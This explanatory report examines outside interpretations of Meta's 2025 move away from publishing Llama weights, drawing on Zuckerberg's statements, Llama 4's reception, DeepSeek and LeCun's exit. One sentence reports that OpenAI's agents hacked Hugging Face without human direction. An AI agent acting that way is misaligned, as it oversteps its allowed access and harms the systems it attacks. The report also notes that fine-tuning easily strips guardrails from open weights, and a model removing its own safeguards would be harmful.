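# How outsiders read Meta's 2025 retreat from open weights

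## What Meta said about releasing its models, July 2024 to December 2025

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has developed the Llama language models since 2023. Until mid-2025 no American company was better known for letting outsiders download such models and run them on their own machines. In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, announced in November that he was leaving, and in December the press reported that Meta's next main model might stay closed. Meta launched that model in April 2026 as Muse Spark, which *Life After Llama* describes as proprietary. In August 2026 the company again released models for public download, as Nolan reported in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (2026).

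Journalists, investors, open-source advocates and people who work on AI safety mostly explained the retreat by saying that Meta had either fallen behind or recognised the risks late. Both camps could quote Meta in support, because Zuckerberg gave several reasons at once and did not rank them.

### Open weights, open source and closed models

A language model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify it. Open-source AI is a stricter standard. *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, from the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also asks for code, data and a licence that lets people use, study, change and share the system.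 The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and builds the model into its own products or sells access to it.

Meta called Llama open source, but the Open Source Initiative objected for years. In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, it said that the licence discriminates between users, restricts what they may do with the models and, in newer versions, excludes people in the European Union. Gizmodo's *What does open source AI actually mean?* adds that Meta had not fully disclosed its training data. In the statements below, Zuckerberg uses "open source" to mean open weights under Meta's own licence.

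A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, because other people have copies on their own machines. If people misuse a closed model, the company can retrain it, filter requests or shut off an account, since every request passes through its servers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on a small set of examples, so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe?*, this takes little skill or money, and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, already hosts thousands of versions without their guardrails. A company in doubt about a model therefore has some reason to wait, since it can still publish later.

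### The case for openness in July 2024

Zuckerberg made his fullest argument for releasing model weights in a July 2024 essay, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". Some of his reasons concerned society, such as that openness would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. But he also had to explain why a company that spends billions on a model should give it away.

Zuckerberg argued that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue", as *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him, because Meta makes its money from advertising. If a company like OpenAI published its best model, customers could run it themselves and stop paying, but Meta had no such customers to lose. He also wrote that Meta would not give up a "massive advantage" by publishing any one model, because AI development would stay very competitive and the next best model would not be far behind.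 Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes that passage and his argument that open models would be safer than the alternatives. He reasoned that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep bad actors in check.

These arguments hold only under certain conditions. A company that starts charging for a model loses revenue if it also gives the model away. Rivals gain little from a model that is about as good as the others available, but more from one that is well ahead. The safety argument depends on whoever has more computing power being able to stop the harm, which is doubtful where attack is easier than defence. Zuckerberg also allowed for an exception, saying on a podcast in 2024 that he might hold back a model whose capabilities were qualitatively different.

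### The new lab and the Behemoth report

On 30 June 2025 Zuckerberg brought Meta's AI teams together in a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Sharon Goldman of Fortune obtained his internal memo and reported in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org* (2025) that the division included the groups that built Meta's foundation models and products, the long-term research laboratory FAIR, and a new lab for the next generation of models. Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data-labeling company Scale AI, became the division's head and Meta's first chief AI officer. He joined as part of Meta's $14.3 billion deal with Scale. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, took charge of products and applied research. The memo also named eleven researchers who had come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all of which keep their best models closed. The passages Goldman printed don't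 mention openness, and the technology writer M.G. Siegler noticed that Zuckerberg's public post about the new effort didn't either.

Two weeks later, on 14 July, Eli Tan reported in The New York Times that a small group of the lab's leaders, including Wang, had discussed abandoning Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, and developing a closed model instead. He cited two unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. Meta had finished training Behemoth but delayed its release because it performed poorly in internal tests. Teams stopped running new tests on it after the company announced the new lab. Slashdot's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab Considers Shift To Closed AI Model*, which relays the report, stresses that the talks were preliminary and that any change needed Zuckerberg's approval.

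A Meta spokesperson replied, "Our position on open source AI is unchanged." The spokesperson said the company planned "to continue releasing leading open source models", had never released everything it developed, and expected to go on training "a mix of open and closed models". The spokesperson had no comment on Behemoth, according to TechCrunch's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*.

Siegler, in *Open Source AI was the Path Forward*, found the claim of continuity absurd, since a closed model from the new lab would reverse the strategy of a year before. He has a point, though the statement was worded carefully enough to remain true after such a reversal. "Leading open source models" can mean that Meta will publish its leading models, which is how most people had understood the 2024 essay. It can also mean that whatever Meta publishes will lead among open models, which Meta could achieve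 while keeping its best system private. The phrase about a "mix" doesn't specify whether the flagship will be open or closed. Siegler expected Meta to do what he saw its rivals moving toward, which was to keep the newest models closed and selectively publish older or smaller ones.

### The letter and the earnings call of 30 July

Zuckerberg's own statement came in a short public letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*. Most of it describes a future in which everyone has an AI that knows them well and helps them towards their goals. In the one paragraph on openness, he wrote that the benefits should reach people as broadly as possible, but that superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns", and Meta would need to be rigorous about these risks and "careful about what we choose to open source". He added that Meta should still aim to empower people as much as possible. The paragraph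 doesn't name a particular danger or a test that a model would have to pass before release.

On Meta's quarterly call with investors that afternoon, Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked how Zuckerberg's thinking on open source had changed "as you pursue superintelligence" and as Meta sought "even greater returns on your significant infrastructure investments". Zuckerberg's short reply, in the transcript of Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), made three separate arguments.

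He began by saying, "I don't think that our thinking has particularly changed on this," and that Meta had always published some models and kept others. With this he denied that there was anything to explain, without giving a reason for withholding any particular model. His account of the history is true as far as it goes. TechCrunch noted that Meta already ran more advanced closed models internally, including those behind its assistant, Meta AI. But Meta had stood out because it published its main models, and the fact that it had kept others back does not settle whether it would go on publishing the main ones.

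Zuckerberg then said that some models were becoming so big that they were "just not practical for a lot of other people to use", and that Meta had to ask whether sharing them was useful or "really just primarily helping competitors". The reasoning is that small developers cannot run a giant model but rivals with their own data centres can, so as models grow, the public gains less from a release while competitors gain as much as before. This leaves out cloud companies, which can run a large open model for small customers. The argument does not depend on superintelligence, so it could apply immediately to a model the size of Behemoth. It fits poorly with the 2024 essay, in which Zuckerberg had dismissed the worry about helping rivals.

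Zuckerberg mentioned safety last. "As you approach real superintelligence", he said, there is "a whole different set of safety concerns", and he referred listeners to the letter. This argument concerned systems that Meta did not yet have. He described superintelligence as "in sight", but the self-improvement he had begun to see in Meta's systems as "slow for now". So the safety argument can hardly explain the talks about dropping Behemoth, a model that Meta had reportedly delayed because it was too weak.

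Zuckerberg concluded that Meta would keep publishing models and remain a leader in doing so, but would continue not to publish everything. He did not say which argument would decide whether Meta published its next flagship, and he did not mention selling access to a model. Later in the call, Ron Josey of Citi asked what the coming models would do for Meta AI, "particularly with Behemoth coming online at some point". Zuckerberg talked about Llama 4.1 but did not mention Behemoth.

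Commentators mostly developed one part of this. Nolan's Fortune article on the letter, published the next morning, put the risks of superintelligence in its headline. On her reading, Meta's AI might "soon be too powerful to be left open to the world". She wrote that the risks Zuckerberg had cited included the possibility that AI could become a force for replacing much of society. In the letter, that phrase comes a paragraph later, where he discusses the purposes AI will serve, and it has no obvious connection with publishing weights. She also set out the commercial argument for closed models.

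On the same day, a columnist in Advisor Perspectives (2025) called the change "a critical pivot" and thought Zuckerberg had strongly hinted that personal superintelligence would be closed to outsiders. The columnist acknowledged that the line about being careful concerned safety, but emphasized what it meant for the business. Engadget rejected the claim of continuity, finding the answer "notably different" from the 2024 essay. Two weeks earlier, TechCrunch had read the same history differently, suggesting that if Meta did move to closed models, openness might have been a strategy all along, and that Zuckerberg's earlier reservations pointed in that direction.

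### The December reports on Avocado

By the end of the year attention had moved from Behemoth to its successor, known internally as Avocado. On 9 December CNBC's *From Llamas to Avocados* (2025) described Avocado as a frontier model, meant to be among the most capable in existence, and reported that Wang's small unit, TBD Lab, was building it. Many at Meta had expected it before the new year, but the plan was now the first quarter of 2026. Citing people familiar with the matter, CNBC wrote that it "could be a proprietary model". Bloomberg followed a day later with a story that the Los Angeles Times printed as *Inside Meta's gamble on monetizable AI tech* (Wagner and Griffin, 2025). It reported that Avocado "may be launched as a 'closed' model" to which Meta could sell access, and that the launch would probably come in the spring.

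Both reports rely on unnamed sources for every relevant claim. Meta told CNBC only that training of the new model was "going according to plan" with no meaningful change in timing. This responded to the reported delay but did not address the question of release.

CNBC's unnamed sources called the poor reception of Llama 4 a significant catalyst for the change. They also said that some at Meta were upset when the Chinese company DeepSeek built parts of Llama's architecture into its R1 model, which CNBC said underscored "the risks of open source". The risk here is that a competitor profits, whereas the July letter had raised novel safety concerns. According to Wagner and Griffin, Wang favoured closed models. Their sources, also unnamed, added that his group was using distillation, training Avocado partly on the outputs of Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.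 All three are open-weight families, so on this account Meta was using models its rivals had published to train one it might not publish itself. *Meta Said to Shift to Profit-Driven AI Model Development Using Alibaba's Qwen* (Sun, 2025) relays Bloomberg's report that, after the Llama 4 launch, Meta told some staff to stop talking publicly about open source and Llama while its leaders reconsidered.

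The caution in the original reports was sometimes lost, even on Bloomberg's own page. The opening sentence of Bloomberg Law's *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) describes Zuckerberg as already turning the company towards a model "customers pay to use", and "may" appears only in the next paragraph. Sun's first sentence omits "may" and says Meta is moving to a proprietary model. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly working on a new AI model called 'Avocado'* kept the "could" from both reports, and still had to rely on what Zuckerberg had said in the summer for the company's public position.

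Zuckerberg's public remarks showed one sign of change. He had given Llama a whole section of his opening remarks on the January 2025 earnings call, and by CNBC's count he mentioned the name once in October. This shows that his attention had moved elsewhere, but it is weak evidence about licensing, since a company may stop promoting a disappointing product whether or not it plans to publish the next one. In December, Engadget could not tell what Avocado would mean for Llama. Notebookcheck had written that Meta abandoned Behemoth after disappointing tests, while Engadget still described it as delayed. As far as anyone outside the company could tell, Meta had not decided whether to publish Avocado's weights, at launch or later, or whether to charge outsiders to use the model.

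## The view that Meta closed up because it was losing and needed revenue

In the strongest version of the commercial explanation, Meta gave Llama away because it expected outside developers to improve the models and make them the industry standard. In April 2025 Llama 4 disappointed those developers, and Meta held back Behemoth because it wasn't good enough. By then DeepSeek had overtaken Meta with a model anyone could download, by some accounts using Meta's own published work. Meanwhile Meta was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on computing and offering researchers pay unprecedented in the industry, and it had no AI model to sell. On this view, a company in that position would stop publishing its best work whatever it thought about the dangers of AI.

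### What went wrong with Llama 4 and Behemoth

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. Both use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the network into parallel parts called experts and sends each token (a word or a piece of one) through only a few of them. Scout has 109 billion parameters and Maverick has 400 billion, but each uses only 17 billion on any one token. The announcement, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), promoted Maverick's performance relative to its cost and cited a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site that ranks models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers.

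That score had come from an "experimental chat version" that Meta did not publish. In a statement reprinted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please human judges. LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the tuned model gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). The downloadable version later ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five*, called the release disappointing and "in at least one case, deceptive".

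The published models were better than this reception suggests. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought their test scores were solid. In his post *Llama 4* (2025), he complained mainly that Meta had built them for the wrong people. Academics and hobbyists had adopted earlier Llamas because the smaller ones ran on modest hardware, but even Scout needs enough memory for 109 billion parameters. The licence also required anyone who built on Llama to put its name on the result, while DeepSeek had released its latest flagship under the MIT licence, which has no such condition. Lambert concluded that Llama was "no longer the open standard".

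Meta announced Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters (288 billion active per token), while it was still in training. Meta said it beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests, but Lambert pointed out that Google's newer Gemini 2.5 Pro was already ahead of it. Citing The Wall Street Journal, Nusca (2025) reported in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* that the planned release slipped from April to June and then to "fall or later". RTÉ, citing the same Journal report in *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model*, wrote that some staff doubted whether the model improved enough on earlier ones to justify a release.

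The most detailed account of the failure comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025), in *Meta Superintelligence*, blame four things:

- **Attention.** A language model relates each token to the ones before it, and the cost of doing so grows with the square of the text's length. To save memory, Meta split the text into fixed blocks. The first token of a block could then not see the previous block, except through a few layers that covered the whole text. A chain of reasoning longer than one block suffered.
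- **Routing.** In most mixture-of-experts models each token goes to the experts that score highest for it. Meta began with the reverse, in which each expert picks its highest-scoring tokens. If *T* tokens each go to *K* of *E* experts on average, every expert picks *K* × *T* / *E* of them, so all the experts get equal work. This suits training, where an expert can choose among more than 100,000 tokens at once, but a model in use produces one token at a time and leaves the experts little to choose from. Meta changed to the usual method partway through, and the model came out worse than if it had used that method from the start.
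- **Data.** Meta also switched during training from public collections of web pages to the output of its own crawler, and had trouble cleaning it and removing duplicates.
- **Management.** Teams pursued competing ideas, nobody had the authority to choose between them, and some design choices went into the model without proper tests.

Patel and colleagues present this as their belief and cite nobody inside Meta for it. If they are roughly right, publishing weights had nothing to do with the failure, since a closed laboratory could have made all of these mistakes. The failure explains why Zuckerberg wanted new people, but it doesn't yet explain why he might want a closed model.

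### Whether DeepSeek used Llama

The claim that Meta's openness helped a rival would fill that gap, but its versions vary widely in strength. After DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, LeCun, who was still at Meta, wrote that DeepSeek had "profited from open research and open source (e.g. PyTorch and Llama from Meta)", as IBTimes UK's *'The Power of Open Source'* quotes him. PyTorch is a software library for building neural networks. LeCun meant this as a point in favour of openness, because DeepSeek had published its own work in turn and "everyone can profit from it", as Windows Central quotes him. In December CNBC's sources said that DeepSeek had built parts of Llama's architecture into R1. Siegler went furthest. In mid-July he wrote that DeepSeek "may have" distilled Llama, meaning trained on its outputs, and by the end of the month his *Meta's 'MoE' Mistake* described R1 as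 "largely distilled from Llama".

DeepSeek gives a different account. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) says the company trained R1 on top of its own base model, which it had trained on web pages and e-books without adding synthetic text. The paper acknowledges that some of those pages contained answers from OpenAI's models and that the base model may have picked up abilities from them indirectly.

DeepSeek used Llama after building R1, when it distilled R1 into six smaller models with about 800,000 samples, as *R1dacted* (2025) recounts. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) lists the models DeepSeek started from: four were versions of Qwen, and the other two were Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The distillation that DeepSeek documented therefore transferred abilities from R1 to Llama. The Next Web's *What we can learn from Avocado* (2026) treats the Llama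 variants as proof that Meta gave a competitor "crucial leverage". They did give DeepSeek a popular way to spread R1's abilities, but DeepSeek had already built R1 when it made them.

A company that had trained on a competitor's outputs might not admit it, so the paper doesn't settle the matter. But Siegler gives no evidence for "largely". The claim about architecture can be true only of components, because R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, while the Llama models of the time were dense, meaning they used every parameter on every token.

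There is at least as much evidence that Meta learned from DeepSeek. CNBC's *Meta's AI spending spree is Wall Street's focus in second-quarter earnings* (2025) cites unnamed people who said that DeepSeek's R1 had surprised Meta and made it rethink Llama's design. Some staff wanted to keep the dense architecture, which outside developers find easier to adapt. Meta chose mixture-of-experts, partly because of DeepSeek's success, and disappointed developers who had hoped for a better Llama 3.

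DeepSeek did publish a better model than Meta's under a freer licence, and Patel and colleagues call that loss of the open-weight lead "the real wake-up call". Meta's leaders may also have believed the stronger story about DeepSeek. If so, their belief would help explain their decisions even if the story was false.

### Siegler's case and the cost of Llama

Siegler's main charge, which does not depend on DeepSeek, is that he saw little sign openness had helped Llama. He made it in "Meta's Open Source AI Mistake", a post published a couple of weeks before The New York Times reported the talks about a closed model. Zuckerberg had kept saying that outsiders building on Llama would put Meta ahead of its competitors, much as outside work had improved some of its database software, but this had not happened. Siegler thought it unfair to blame openness for Llama's troubles. He compared the policy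 to Facebook's early bet on the web technology HTML5, a bet Zuckerberg later called his biggest mistake.

A difference between open-weight models and open-source software supports Siegler's view. People who fix a bug in an open-source program can send the fix back, and the next version includes it. Someone who fine-tunes Llama creates a separate model. Meta can learn from that work, but it still has to train the next Llama itself and pay for it. Meta asked partners to share the expense, but Siegler reports that none agreed. *Why Buy the Llama When You Can Get the Model For Free?* observes that Microsoft, Google and Amazon could expect AI to raise their sales, but Meta sold neither models nor cloud services.

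By the summer of 2025 Meta was spending much more. Its capital spending reached $17 billion in the second quarter, according to Fortune (2025). For the whole year it planned $66 billion to $72 billion, which Constellation Research put at about $30 billion more than in 2024. Patel and colleagues reported that a typical offer to a researcher for the new lab was $200 million over four years. TechCrunch, in an article that BusinessGhana reposted, described Meta as under pressure to "monetize beyond ads". In December, Bloomberg's sources described Avocado as a model that Meta might sell access to. They also said that openness had lost support inside the company after Llama 4, according to The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado*.

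The claim that Meta needed revenue is too strong. In the same second quarter, Meta (2025) reported revenue of $47.5 billion, up 22 percent, and operating profit of $20.4 billion, up 38 percent. Advertising could pay for the computing. Meta had difficulty showing that the models would earn back their cost. Selling access was one way to do that. Another was using the models to improve its advertising and apps, which it could do while still publishing the weights. The evidence that Meta had chosen to sell access is what unnamed sources told Bloomberg.

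In mid-July Siegler had also predicted that Meta would close its best models and publish only lesser ones. In April 2026 Axios reported that Meta planned to publish versions of its new models eventually, after holding some parts back and checking for new safety risks. In *Meta's "Open"-ish New AI Models*, Siegler quoted his prediction and added "Bingo". Meta then released Muse Spark as a closed model.

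The forecast was a good one, and he made it before the July letter brought safety into the discussion. But a company worried about dangerous capabilities would probably also hold back its strongest model and publish weaker ones after testing them, so the forecast's success does little to help us choose between the commercial explanation and the safety one. Siegler rejected the safety explanation on other grounds in *A Personal Read of 'Personal Superintelligence'*. He found it "weird" that safety had not mattered to Meta when much of the industry objected to the Llama releases, and he noted that the letter came out just before an earnings call at which Zuckerberg had a failed model to explain.

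### What investors reacted to

Investors had the most obvious interest in whether Meta's models made money. In April, Lambert wondered how Zuckerberg would justify Llama's cost to shareholders, and in July a JPMorgan analyst asked Zuckerberg about openness and returns in the same question. But Meta's share price is a poor measure of what investors thought of open weights.

On 30 July 2025, the day of the letter, Meta's shares rose by as much as 11 percent in after-hours trading, according to Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"* (2025). Meta's earnings report could explain the whole rise, which need not mean that investors welcomed a more closed Meta. Zuckerberg published the letter in the morning, and the shares jumped after the results came out in the evening. Meta earned $7.14 a share, compared with the $5.88 analysts had expected,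 and forecast revenue of at least $47.5 billion for the next quarter, compared with their estimate of about $46.2 billion. A day earlier, The Star's *Meta's year of bold 'superintelligence' bets unlikely to pump profits* (2025) had reported that Wall Street expected the slowest profit growth in two years.

Analysts' comments that day were mostly about growth and spending. Cheddar quoted a Forrester research director as saying that AI was helping to "future proof" Meta as a growth company. Constellation Research described Zuckerberg's vision as "definitely not open source", but only in passing, in an article about whether Meta could afford its spending.

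Share price moves on other days are also hard to interpret. Meta's shares fell by more than 2 percent on the day of the Behemoth report in May 2025, as Quartz noted. Meta didn't report earnings that day, but the news was that an expensive model had disappointed, which shareholders would dislike whatever the model's licence. In July 2026 the shares fell by as much as 12 percent after quarterly profit dropped and executives avoided questions about when the AI spending would pay off, according to TheWrap's *Investors Are Getting Fed Up With Meta's Pricey AI Bet*. These falls are consistent with investors wanting returns from AI, but they don't show that investors thought closed weights were the way to get them.

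### What the advocates of open models counted

Supporters of open models largely agreed that Llama had fallen behind, but they drew a different lesson. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, had told The New York Times in January 2025 that in a technology race "the best way to compete is to share code", as quoted in Open Source Ecology's *Open AI*. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* later described openness as becoming the norm among Chinese developers. If Delangue was right, Meta was giving up the method that its strongest open competitors were using to compete with it.

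Lambert developed this argument most fully. On 4 August 2025, five days after Zuckerberg's letter, he launched the ATOM Project with the Interconnects essay *Towards American Truly Open Models*. He counted at least five Chinese laboratories whose open models matched or beat the best American ones, while the United States relied mainly on Meta. He compared this to running "a solo athlete" against a team and complaining when the athlete did not win every race.

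Lambert thought the main harm was to American research. Scientists need models they can open up and modify, and much of the work on a popular new training method, reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers, already used Alibaba's Qwen. He also mentioned worries about censored answers and hidden backdoors in Chinese models. He proposed at least one American laboratory devoted to open models, with 10,000 or more of the most advanced AI chips. None of these harms appears in Meta's accounts, so the commercial explanation of its conduct can be correct even if Lambert is right about them.

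Later figures show how far Llama fell. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open models by their downloads from Hugging Face, the number of modified versions uploaded there, and their traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Qwen overtook Llama in total downloads in September 2025, and by March 2026 it had 942 million to Llama's 476 million. DeepSeek had only 128 million downloads in January 2026, but its large models handled up to 75.6 percent of the open-model traffic in the OpenRouter data in June 2025. Meta's share of that traffic fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero by August.

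These measures are rough. Automated tests inflate download counts, and a company that serves millions of people from its own copy of a model counts as one download. OpenRouter supplied figures only for each month's ten most-used open models, so "zero" means no Llama was among them. Older Llamas remained popular, and Llama 3.1 8B was still the most downloaded model of its size in May 2026. Neither Scout nor Maverick made the top ten for its size.

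Llama's share of new modified versions peaked at 44 percent in August 2024, a month after Zuckerberg's essay praising openness, and had fallen to 11 percent by February 2026. Lambert and Brand connect the start of Qwen's rise with the release of Qwen 2.5 in September 2024, well before Llama 4. Meta was therefore losing developers while it was still publishing its main models, which supports the commercial view. But those developers went to other open models, which supports Lambert's argument. American models could also still attract developers. Six months after its release, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model of similar size had at the same age.

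### Why a company that is behind might stay open

If Meta was losing, it arguably had less reason to close its models. Competitors learn little from the weights of a mediocre model, and customers won't pay much for it. Giving it away still earns some goodwill and puts pressure on the prices of better models. Zuckerberg argued in his 2024 essay that publishing a model gives up little advantage when others are about as good.

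Muse Spark strengthens the objection. Meta kept the model closed, but according to SemiAnalysis, it trailed DeepSeek v4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, two Chinese open-weight models from about the same time, on most benchmarks. Rivals who wanted to study a strong model could already download a better one. Siegler had thought Meta's policy might be right, but after the company began publishing weights again in August 2026, he wrote in *Meta's Open Weight Whiplash* that leaving openness "may have been a mistake".

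Proponents of the commercial view can answer most of these objections by specifying which competitors Meta was losing to. In 2023 and 2024 Meta trailed the best closed models but led the open ones, and it benefited from openness because developers who wanted an open model chose Llama. In 2025 it also trailed open competitors, DeepSeek and Qwen. An open model that is second or third best attracts far fewer developers, and anyone can test it and publish the results, as Meta found with Llama 4.

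Meta was also deciding about a model it had not finished. It had hired its new lab to catch up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and if the lab succeeded, Meta would have a model it could sell and others would want to copy. Because publication is irreversible, it made sense to keep the weights private until Meta knew how good the model was. On this version of the argument, Meta closed up because it hoped to be ahead soon, and it should become more open whenever that hope fades. Siegler's newest forecast follows the same logic. In August 2026 he guessed that if Watermelon, Meta's next big model, matched the best in the world, Meta would keep its weights private and use it to train a lesser model for release.

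## What Yann LeCun's departure was taken to show

LeCun was the person at Meta whom outsiders most associated with openness. He had founded its research laboratory, FAIR, and had said that "the platform that will win will be the open one". In July 2025, after the talks about a closed model became public, Siegler noticed that LeCun kept reposting other people's arguments for open-source AI on X. When LeCun left four months later, outsiders could easily connect his exit with the change in release policy.

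### The exit and the new company

On 11 November 2025 the Financial Times reported that LeCun had told colleagues he would leave to start a company. Smith (2025) summarised the report for Fortune in *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor* and wrote that he was already in early talks to raise money for the company. LeCun confirmed the news on 19 November in a memo to staff and a public post, and said he would stay until the end of the year. Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025) reported that Meta planned to become a partner of the new company but had not settled the details.

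The company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, took its name from a research programme LeCun had pursued at FAIR and New York University. In December, before the company had launched, he was seeking €500 million at a valuation of about $3.5 billion. Smith (2025) wrote in *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* that such a price for a business without revenue had added to worries about an AI bubble. LeCun became executive chairman and chose Alexandre LeBrun, founder of the French health-technology company Nabla, as chief executive.

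In March 2026 AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion, more than it had sought, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. It was Europe's largest seed round (a company's first major fundraising). *Meta’s ex AI boss is convinced his former employer is betting on...* (Oreskovic, 2026) lists Nvidia, Jeff Bezos's investment firm and Singapore's Temasek among the backers, and puts the staff at about a dozen. Meta's former vice-president for Europe, Laurent Solly, joined as chief operating officer. Meta did not invest. The two companies were still discussing a partnership, according to eWeek's *Yann LeCun, Meta’s Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup*, and LeCun suggested that his models might one day run assistants on Meta's smart glasses.

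The fundraising shows that investors were willing to put money into the chance that LeCun might be right about the science. It doesn't show what they thought of Meta's release policy, and it is weak evidence that they doubted language models, since Nvidia, one of the investors, also sells chips to the companies that build them.

### Why LeCun thinks language models are a dead end

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. LeCun accepts that this produces useful systems, but in an interview for WIRED's *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion to Build AI*, he called the idea of extending them to human-level intelligence "complete nonsense".

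Part of LeCun's argument is that most human reasoning is grounded in the physical world, and much of what people know about that world never gets written down. A small child learns that an unsupported cup will fall by watching things fall. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that at a conference in Paris in July 2026, LeCun argued that a child learns more about the world this way than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. He also thinks fluent language makes people overestimate the systems that produce it. *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (Brown University, 2026) quotes him telling an audience in April that these systems "fool us into thinking they are smart".

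The rest of the argument concerns planning, which requires a system to predict what each possible action would do. A model trained to continue text can describe what happens when someone pushes a cup off a table, but LeCun thinks it has no dependable internal picture of the cup and table for working this out.

A world model is meant to supply that picture, and it learns largely from video. LeCun's proposed design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network turns the visible part of a video into a set of numbers that represents its content, and another uses those numbers to predict the corresponding numbers for a hidden part. JEPA can leave out unpredictable details because it never has to generate the hidden part's pixels. Most pixels depend on details that nobody could foresee, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind, so a model trained to predict every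 pixel of the next frame would use much of its capacity on them.

To plan, the system also needs to predict the state that would follow a proposed action. It can then compare several sequences of actions and pick the one whose predicted result comes closest to its goal. LeCun developed a version for video, V-JEPA, at Meta, and AMI Labs is building on it.

LeCun's criticism of language models is more convincing for the physical world than for work on a computer. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face without human direction, and it is hard to see how they could have done that without some kind of planning. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun, asked about such incidents, said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in badly designed test environments. His answer assigns blame but doesn't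 explain how systems he regards as a dead end managed the hack.

World models are also unproven. Before he left Meta, LeCun said they might take about a decade to mature. In January 2026 he expected early "baby" versions within a year and full-scale systems a few years later, but added that there might be an obstacle he hadn't seen.

### How outsiders explained the exit

Technology reporters often presented LeCun's departure as a case of talent leaving a company in turmoil. SiliconANGLE's first-day article, *Meta Chief AI Scientist Yann Lecun exits company* (2025), noted that LeCun had reported to Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, until the summer's reorganisation put him under Alexandr Wang. Meta had also hired Shengjia Zhao from OpenAI as chief scientist of the new division, although LeCun was still chief AI scientist of the whole company. The article also cited Bloomberg's report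 that LeCun had "clashed with others internally". eWeek's *AI Godfather Slams Meta's $300M Bet on 29-Year-Old Boss* reported LeCun's criticisms alongside the exit of Rishabh Agarwal, a researcher who left five months after Meta hired him from Google DeepMind.

There was turmoil, but the new reporting line may have mattered less than it appeared to. LeCun says in VnExpress' *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’* that Wang was only briefly his superior and did not direct his work.

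Others saw the end of a research tradition. Former employees had told Fortune earlier in 2025 that FAIR was "dying a slow death" as Meta favoured commercial teams. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, and FAIR lost many staff, including some senior directors. Smith concluded that LeCun's exit reflected a disagreement about "the role of research" in an industry driven by product deadlines.

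This reading easily conflates two kinds of openness. FAIR was open in the academic sense that its scientists published their work and could pursue questions with no immediate product in view. Whether Meta publishes the weights of its main language model is a separate decision, so FAIR could lose people and influence while the weights stayed open. Smith notes that more than half of the people who wrote the original Llama paper left within months of its publication. That was long before the 2025 talks about a closed model, and Meta kept publishing Llama models for years afterwards.

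The closest link between LeCun's exit and open weights comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, quoted at length in parlonsfutur's *Départ de Yann LeCun, frustrations de la nouvelle équipe*. The newsletter also invited its readers to invest in LeCun's company, but the passages used here are quotations from the press. Bloomberg reported that he left partly because he couldn't get enough resources, and that some employees had earlier been encouraged to keep him, "a big proponent of open-source technology", away from public events. It also reported that Meta no longer saw him as representative of its AI strategy and did not trust him to stay on message.

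If the sources are right, this is evidence that Meta's public message had changed by the autumn. But LeCun was off message on two subjects. He praised open models while Meta was reconsidering them, and he said language models would never reach human-level intelligence while Meta was paying enormous sums to people building them. His claim about language models was probably more embarrassing for a company trying to recruit for a "superintelligence" lab.

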